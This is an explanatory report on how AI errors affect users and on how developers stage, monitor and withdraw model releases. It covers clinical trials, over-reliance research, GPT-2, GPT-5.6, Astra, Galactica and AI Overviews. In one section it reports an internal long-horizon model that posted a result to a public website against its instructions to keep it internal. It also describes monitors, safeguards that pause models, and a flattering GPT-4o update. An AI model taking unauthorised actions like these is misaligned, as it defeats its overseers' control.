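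*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Clinicians make every decision, but as they fill in a patient's record, GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green tick, a yellow warning they can open or ignore, or a red alert they must acknowledge before going on.

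In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The last two columns below are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
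|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The tool left most errors in place, but even a modest relative reduction is worth having when errors are this common. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the reduction in treatment errors would mean nearly 29,000 fewer visits with such an error each year.

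These error rates are uncertain because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). The doctors also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

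In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviews of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

The way Penda introduced the tool made a large difference. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians were ignoring many red alerts, and the final alert was still red in 35–40% of visits. The share was about the same in the control group, where the tool ran but nobody saw its output. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits left with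 a red alert fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they seem to have learned from earlier ones.

A later randomized trial of 9,691 Penda patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool benefits patients. The trial measured treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back or an unplanned escalation to emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect.

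Expert reviewers did more often rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had the tool, much as in the first study. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It also offered clinicians no incentives to use the tool. One of Penda's clinical officers told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". Such cases, and cases of serious harm, may be too rare to show up among 9,691 patients.

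### Who uses the model, and when it speaks up

A person who asks a model about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and then judge the reply, usually without medical knowledge. A clinical officer has already examined the patient and written down the findings, so the model starts with much better information. The clinician has also reached a view before the model comments, so a false alert does harm only if it leads the clinician to abandon a better decision.

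The control groups also matter. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with search engines, which already give people a good deal of medical information. The clinicians in Penda's control group were busy and, by the raters' standards, made treatment errors in more than half of visits, so a second reader had many errors to catch.

Training does not protect clinicians completely. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to click a button to open. Local doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 cases, or 58%. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, though this still came to 118 cases in which the tool reduced a risk. Follow-up reviews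 found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

The gap between 58% and 22% could reflect clinicians' reluctance to change course more than poor judgement of the model. In most of the cases that reviewers had flagged as major, the tool had failed to point out a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing a plan.

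Other trials with medically trained users have given mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarizes two earlier trials with qualified physicians. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The other found a modest improvement in patient care tasks. Students may have had more to gain, since few could have solved the cases unaided.

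Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he argues that clinicians still do better than chatbots in real situations. His advice is good for anyone who can easily see a clinician. For people whose only alternative is a search engine, the results of Bean and colleagues suggest that using a chatbot instead makes little difference to what they decide to do.

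### Checking facts with a chatbot or a search engine

Most questions to chatbots are not about symptoms, and there is less evidence on ordinary fact-finding. *Althea* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true, some using one of two versions of a fact-checking chatbot, some searching for evidence themselves and some with no help. In a later round, people who had used either version of the chatbot were right about 58% of the time, compared with 49.3% for those who had received no help and 77.1% for those who had searched. Assignment to the search group was not fully random, so its members may have been better at the task to begin with. Still, the result suggests that people who find evidence themselves may learn something about checking claims that they do not learn from reading a chatbot's verdict.

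*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a study in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. A correct answer from the chatbot helped them greatly, and those who also consulted other AI sources did better. The number of ordinary web pages they opened had almost no effect on their accuracy. However, participants chose how many pages to open and may have opened more for hard questions, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

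### Whether users notice confident errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so it was reliably right for some participants and reliably wrong for others.

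When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right persuaded them no more often, at 38%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, people followed the model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%.

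The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants had little knowledge to check the model against. People asking about their own work would probably catch more errors. But many questions to chatbots are about things the user does not know, and often nothing happens afterward to reveal a wrong answer. Someone given the wrong date for a treaty, for example, may never find out.

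Access to a bad model can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. With the model, the share of questions people got right fell from 27% to 9%, and the share on which they admitted ignorance fell from 44% to 3%. If both figures are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of right answers only to 16%. The experiment shows how far people will follow a bad model, but it provides little evidence of how often a good one misleads them.

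Checking only the answers that look wrong is a poor way to catch errors. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some users said they verify an answer when it seems suspicious. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent, so well-written false answers are the ones these users are most likely to leave unchecked.

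*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on how people worked with a model whose replies contained planted errors. Those who were rarely misled tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a reply. Those who accepted more of the errors kept going back to the model's text. The people who were rarely misled may have been more careful to begin with, so adopting their habits would not necessarily help everyone.

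### When fewer errors mean less checking

If users check less as a model improves, part of the improvement is lost. A simple formula shows how much. Let p be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that users catch, b the benefit of a right answer and h the harm of an error that someone believes. The average value of an answer is then

(1 − p)b − p(1 − d)h

The table applies it with inputs that are all invented, including b = 1 and h = 20, which make one believed error cancel out 20 right answers.

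| Error rate (p) | Share of errors caught (d) | Believed errors per 1,000 answers | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 25 | 0.45 |
| 4% | 50% | 20 | 0.56 |
| 4% | 36% | 26 | 0.45 |
| 4% | 10% | 36 | 0.24 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% raises the value of an answer if users keep catching 50% of errors. If they become less careful and catch only 10%, the value falls from 0.45 to 0.24, because they believe more errors even though the model makes fewer. The more accurate model is more valuable as long as users catch more than about 36% of errors.

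The comparison with doing without AI can change too. Suppose a web search would give the right answer 70% of the time and lead the user to believe something false 2% of the time. On the same scale, the search is worth 0.30, less than the old model with careful users but more than the new model with careless users.

The formula leaves out the time spent checking, which people save if they stop. It also assumes that users accept every right answer, but the Penda clinicians ignored a lot of good advice.

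Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason to expect d to fall. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes studies in which people monitoring a reliable system checked it less as its failures became rarer, and observers got worse at spotting a signal when it appeared less often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly argues that users who know a language model is usually right will stop checking individual answers, but it reports no experiment.

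In the closest experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them AI advice of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who were less inclined to pick the candidate it recommended.

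Other evidence suggests that people usually trust good systems too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic aids finds that people rely on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. They therefore lose some of the benefit by overruling it when it is right. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than no aid. An improvement that lifts a model above that threshold should help even if its users become somewhat less careful.

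None of these studies measures how d changes when a chatbot's error rate falls from 5% to 4%. A drop in d from 50% to 10% after such a small improvement seems unlikely, though users might become that much less careful over several generations of models. The error rates in OpenAI's system cards measure only p. A developer could estimate d by showing users real errors from each model and counting how many they catch. It could also test the model with real users before release, as Bean and colleagues recommend. If one group used the new model, one the old model and one no AI, the developer could compare how well each group did without estimating d.

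## Staged release

A developer can give a new model to a few people before a full launch, see what goes wrong, and then decide whether to give more people access. OpenAI made this practice widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, although its reasons had little to do with the model's mistakes.

### GPT-2 and its four sizes

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the smallest in February 2019 and the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tend to write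 coherent text more reliably, which would also make them more useful to propagandists.

OpenAI used the intervals for research. In May it published texts written by all four versions, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text before the larger models were public. Four institutions studied the model under special agreements. Cornell University tested how easily machine-written disinformation misleads people, and found that larger models brought diminishing returns. A centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still work after someone retrains the model on a particular subject.

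OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no large-scale misuse. This is good evidence about people with little skill, but much weaker evidence about state-backed groups, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe.

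By November, withholding the largest version of GPT-2 offered little protection, because OpenAI had already described the model and others could rebuild it. A group at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that rebuilding it was feasible. A student at the Technical University of Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers.

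Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI spent nine months on research with outside partners, which suggests that its caution was at least partly sincere. But OpenAI also monitored talk of misuse and attributed much of it to the media attention after the launch, so its warnings may have drawn some of the people it was worried about to GPT-2. The release schedule is consistent with a desire for publicity, concern about misuse, or both.

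Whatever OpenAI's motive for delaying GPT-2's full release, the delay produced useful findings about detection and low-skilled misuse. The main chapters of OpenAI's report cover beneficial uses, misuse, detection and bias, but none covers how often GPT-2's statements were true. OpenAI was more worried about people using the model to lie than about people being misled by its errors.

### Size, users and features

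Irene Solaiman later moved to Hugging Face, where she placed GPT-2 and other systems on a scale from closed to open. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

- Fully closed, when nobody outside the developer can use the system.
- Gradual or staged, when the developer widens access over time.
- Hosted, when people use the model through the developer's website or app.
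- Cloud-based or through an API, an interface that lets customers' own software send requests to the model.
- Downloadable, when people can get the model's weights.
- Fully open, when they can also get the training data and other components.

Outsiders can examine a system more thoroughly towards the open end, but the developer finds it harder to prevent misuse.

The second level doesn't fit the scale well because it describes a change over time, while the others describe what people can do at a given moment. A staged release can pass through several of the other levels. For example, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service, then through an API seven months later.

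What a developer expands at each stage also matters. GPT-2 was released in increasingly large versions, but a small model's good record may not carry over to a larger one with abilities the small one lacks. A developer can instead give the same model to more and more users, which tests the actual product, though early users may differ from later ones. It can also add features, such as letting a model that only answered questions make purchases, but experience with the first feature is then of little use in judging the risks of the second.

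Only the last two levels on Solaiman's scale are irreversible. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can block a user, change the model or switch it off. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, and its owner can share it or disable safety controls such as content filters. Restricting downloads to approved people makes the model harder to get, but Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether those people share the files. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

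A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses most of its information about the model's errors. The conversations take place on other people's machines, so the developer can't count false answers or find out who received them. To learn from real users while it can still withhold the weights, the developer has to host the model first.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In June 2026 the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 initially only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a reference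 to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials.

OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, arguing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems. Roytburg and Nolan also cite Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics pointed out that a company that was refused permission would have no published criteria to consult and no way to appeal.

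OpenAI had added software that looked for signs of cyberattacks or dangerous biology while GPT-5.6 was writing a reply. In higher-risk cases, the software could pause the reply until a larger model had reviewed the conversation. Such a system can let a harmful reply through or block a harmless one. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to get past its safeguards, but it needed real customers to find out how often they interrupted ordinary work. A small preview is well suited to this because a security engineer whose legitimate request is blocked will notice and probably complain.

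The White House then cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). GPT-5.6 became available in ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are here* (2026) warned that the release might take 24 hours to reach everyone.

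A difference in access is not always a stage in a release. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version of Sol immediately. Free users got the smaller Luna as their default model that week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised the company for giving free users no access to its best reasoning models, and OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than what they had before. Both points are correct, but nothing in this arrangement suggests that free users would get Sol once paying users had tested it. Luna was a different product, and in OpenAI's tests it reduced factual errors less than Sol did on two of three sets of prompts.

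### From OpenAI's staff to everyone

OpenAI treated use by its own staff as the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company's safety framework required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all work in which Astra used tools. The monitoring system alerted people who could stop a job. OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet comply with these rules. It later based the monitoring for outside customers on the design of the internal system.

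OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it took unauthorised actions that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. In one case, its instructions were to post a result only to an internal channel, but it also submitted the result to a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model.

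OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

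The replay was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those same failures in mind. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence, but OpenAI does not say how many jobs the model completed in that time. Still, the company found the problems while few people had access, as a staged release is meant to allow.

Limiting the number of users did not keep all the effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Tests can affect outsiders too. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks that summer, after two models it was testing, neither of them Astra, were involved in the security breach at Hugging Face.

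OpenAI began releasing Astra to outsiders on September 3, starting with organizations in its Daybreak Access program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A day later it was rolling out to Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, and Business customers, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that Plus subscribers also got it that day, but only in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and not in the ordinary chat window.

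In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI had promised a rollout "in phases to everyone". The company extended GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October, according to Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026). By then the GPT-6 family also included Sol and Luna, so users with access to GPT-6 did not necessarily have access to Astra.

OpenAI meant the first outside stage to give organizations time to repair weaknesses in their systems, but few could do much in a day. Its limits on what Astra would do probably gave more protection. Astra would help review and repair code but was set to refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a program that demonstrates an attack. OpenAI planned to relax these limits for defenders over the following weeks through its Daybreak program. People who got Astra on September 4 therefore had the same model as the trusted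 testers, but with its most dangerous uses blocked.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a stage produces n conversations and no harm. Let p be the chance that a conversation causes harm. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in any of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

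The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the rate of harm were above the bound, the chance of seeing no harm would have been less than 5%. The table shows how much harm could still occur within the bound, assuming a hypothetical 100 million conversations in the full release.

| Conversations without harm | Upper bound per million | Harms still possible in 100 million |
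|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 300 |

The true rate may be zero. But after 10,000 clean conversations, the developer cannot rule out 300 harms per million.

This bound is too low if some harms go unnoticed. If users and monitors together notice only a tenth of them, the bound rises to 30/n, so after 10,000 conversations with no harm noticed, the true rate could still be as high as 3,000 harms per million conversations. The bound is also too low if the conversations resemble one another. Ten thousand requests from a few software companies may amount to only a few hundred different situations, and they include hardly any questions about medicines.

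OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after the launch. It warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Ordinary factual errors are frequent enough that developers can measure their rate in a small release stage. If a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds 50 with an error, the rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Even a small preview produces 1,000 answers quickly, but checking them is hard because a false answer usually looks like any other until someone checks it.

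### How online experiments work

A staged release needs a comparison group to show how the new model differs from the old one. If 2% of the first users complain about the new model, the developer still needs to know how many of them would have complained about the old one. To estimate this, developers can run an online experiment, or A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new model and leaves the rest with the old one. With random assignment, two large groups will be much alike in what they know and what they ask, so a difference in outcomes that is too large to be chance should come from the model.

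The developer normally keeps each person on the same model throughout, so that experience with one doesn't affect how they use the other. It also has to choose outcomes that it can measure for millions of people, such as how often users mark an answer as bad, repeat a question or come back the next day, or how often software flags replies that break a policy. OpenAI relied on experiments with real users when it released Sol in August despite a worse result on simulated self-harm conversations.

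These experiments use real users' questions, which no prepared test can fully reproduce. But most of the easily measured outcomes depend on what users notice. The invented figures below show how that can mislead a developer. They assume that users complain about every error they notice and never about a correct answer.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 5% | 8% |
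| Share of errors that users notice | 40% | 20% |
| Answers that lead to a complaint | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers with an error that users believe | 3.0% | 6.4% |

The new model makes more errors, but it writes so convincingly that users notice fewer of them. Complaints fall by a fifth, while the number of errors that users believe more than doubles. A developer that looked only at complaints would release the new model and report an improvement. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had also done well in online experiments before OpenAI withdrew it.

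To avoid this, the developer can take a random sample of answers from both groups and have people check them against reliable sources without knowing which model wrote them. Random assignment makes the two sets of questions comparable, and the checks show whether the answers are correct. This is slower than counting complaints, and having people read users' conversations raises privacy concerns. For some subjects the developer could also ask what happened later, as researchers at Penda Health did by telephoning patients after their visits. However, a chatbot company seldom knows whether a user took the advice.

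Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of conversations go badly with the old model, and the new model raises that share to 6% for the most vulnerable 1% of users but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.04%. An experiment would need about 1.9 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the developer could identify the vulnerable users and compare the models on them alone, about 370 of their conversations with each model would be enough. But the developer may not know who they are, and finding out could require sensitive information about their health or age.

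### Why early users are a poor sample

The first people to get a model are rarely typical users. GPT-5.6 went to trusted companies, and Astra went to selected organizations and then to people who pay for ChatGPT, many of whom use it for work. These users are more likely than most to know the subject they are asking about. They also use the model for tasks such as programming, where a mistake may stop the code from running and so be easier to notice than a wrong date in a history essay.

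Free users get access last, and they probably include more people who have no other source of advice and cannot easily judge an answer. In the experiments described in the previous section, members of the public often failed to pick out the right suggestion from a chatbot, and people without feedback kept trusting a model that was always wrong.

For example, suppose 5% of a model's answers contain an error. If experts notice 80% of these errors, they believe a false answer 1% of the time. If the general public notices only 30%, the figure is 3.5%. Results from an early stage limited to experts would then understate the problem by a factor of 3.5, even with the same model and questions.

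Experts are still useful early users for a model that might be dangerous if misused, since they can find technical faults and repair their own systems. A developer that wants to learn about factual errors would do better to include a small random sample of ordinary users from the start. This exposes some vulnerable people to an unproven model earlier than an experts-only launch would. But they already use the old model, which also makes errors, and a small sample limits how many of them a worse model could mislead.

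### What recent stages were meant to prevent

In 2026 OpenAI used stages mainly against misuse and unauthorised actions. The GPT-5.6 preview tested safeguards against dangerous requests, and the US government asked for it because of concerns about hacking. The internal pause followed unauthorised actions. Concerns about hacking also determined which organizations got Astra first and which features were limited. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of tools for outside customers and can automatically stop activity that seems unauthorised. This monitoring is not designed to catch factual errors, such as the wrong year for a treaty.

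Commercial reasons also played a part. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, and at first limited it to selected customers while it expanded capacity. A gradual launch can therefore look like a safety measure when the developer doesn't have enough computers yet.

Factual error had a smaller role. OpenAI measured it before launch, mostly on stored conversations, and published the results. The hallucination rates in Astra's launch post seem to cover only how often each model misrepresents its own capabilities, not how often it is wrong about the world. The post says that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make inaccurate statements about its capabilities, and the two models' published hallucination rates have the same ratio, which suggests that both come from the same test.

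Developers have good reason to use staged release mainly against misuse, because a single attacker with a powerful model can do a great deal of damage, and restricting access helps keep the model from that person. Factual errors can affect anyone who asks a question the model gets wrong, and restricting access does not make its answers more accurate. A stage limits the number of people misled, but it does little good unless the developer uses that time to look for errors.

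OpenAI could have checked 1,000 of Astra's answers to the selected organizations, its first outside users, and opened the model to subscribers, the second group, only if the error rate was within a limit set in advance. With enough checkers, this might have taken only a day. When it announced the rollout, OpenAI said that paying users would get Astra "over the coming days" and did not make this depend on an error rate.

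## Monitoring after release, and withdrawal

Once a model is available to everyone, its developer can no longer contain an error by limiting access, so it has to notice the error and respond. A company that runs the model on its own computers can respond within a day or so, but may take much longer to notice the error.

### How errors come to light

Many reports come from users, who can mark a ChatGPT answer as good or bad. Some also complain in public or write to the company. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was harming some users. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40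 current and former OpenAI employees.

A developer can also search a sample of conversations for problems that nobody reported, but it has to know what to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 that August, the company analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. OpenAI could hardly have made this estimate from complaints, because people with delusions are unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with them.

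Journalists and outside researchers find errors that ordinary users may be unable to recognise. They cannot correct a model themselves, so they depend on publicity or the company's willingness to listen.

The company then decides how to respond. The quickest option is often to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI did this within a day of concluding that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was faulty. Restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours more, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

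### Meta withdrew Galactica after three days

Meta closed its public demonstration of Galactica on November 17, 2022, three days after opening it, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta had trained the model on 48 million scientific papers and other documents, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, presented language models as "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

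The same paper reported that the largest version of Galactica chose the true answer to only 26% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test covering health, law, finance and other subjects. It did better than two general-purpose models, which scored 21% and 19%, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the score was low. They left verification of the model's statements to future work, though they called it critical for any production use. They also found that Galactica favoured popular papers when it suggested citations, and thought it would probably need additional components before anyone relied on it in a finished product.

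Scientists who tried the demonstration soon found more serious problems. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and found that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that Galactica invented two papers, attributing one to a real researcher at Meta and the other to a real researcher at Google. Black worried that other scientists would cite such papers.

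Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year later that the company had withdrawn the demonstration "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Galactica was a research project that people had mistaken for a product, and that Meta had failed to provide a guide to responsible use and had probably misjudged people's expectations. But Meta had encouraged those expectations by advertising so many practical uses.

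OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, and admitted the same basic fault in its launch post. Meta had also warned its users, so a warning alone does not explain why ChatGPT succeeded. Galactica showed a warning with every answer that its output might be unreliable and that language models tend to hallucinate. Its users therefore saw a warning more often than ChatGPT users who never read the launch post.

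The companies differed more in what they said their models were for. Meta offered its model to scientists as a reference tool. Inventing citations is a disqualifying fault in such a tool, and many of the first users were qualified to spot it. OpenAI presented ChatGPT, a general chatbot, as a research preview and asked people to help find its weaknesses. People who wanted a poem or a draft email could enjoy it even if it was unreliable about history.

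Presentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT on human rankings of its answers, while Taylor and colleagues had not tried instruction tuning, a related way of teaching a model to follow requests, so ChatGPT may have been more useful. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The TruthfulQA scores partly support this, but they do not measure how often a model invents papers.

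Meta had also published Galactica's weights, so closing the website could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. When Meta released its next major model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to apply for access. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, attributed the requirement to the hostile reaction to Galactica. Someone leaked Llama's weights a week after the release.

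### Google kept AI Overviews but showed them less often

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above some search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing absurd summaries, including one that advised using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google kept the feature and published an explanation of the errors at the end of the month.

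In *AI Overviews*, Google said it had tested the feature on typical searches, on attempts to provoke bad answers, and on a share of real search traffic. It blamed many of the errors on the web pages behind the summaries. For example, almost nobody had asked how many rocks a person should eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Sarcastic forum posts caused similar errors. Google also said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

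On this basis, Google argued that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other language models might. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to change the model or its choice of web pages, but it matters much less to readers, who get a false statement presented as true in either case.

Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* accepted that some failed searches were unusual, but said others were ordinary, such as how to make cheese stick to pizza. The old search engine had handled these well. Platformer suggested that Google could have started with a few narrow categories.

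Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of searches where they had not helped. It also tightened the rules for health questions. A search engine can withdraw an AI feature for selected questions because it can still show the ordinary results.

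Outside measurements suggest that overviews became much less common, though they differ on when the decline began. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews showing less often, with less Reddit, data shows* cites a tracker that found overviews on 17.4% of searches in the second half of May and 7.6% afterwards. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* cites another that recorded a fall from 11% to 7% during June. The second tracker's figures had been falling since April, before the nationwide launch, so the bad publicity cannot explain the whole decline.

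Google defended the overviews with a statistic and a comparison, but neither shows how accurate they were. It found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited material, so an overview with a wrong date would not count. Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it already displayed above some results, but it did not say how accurate those were.

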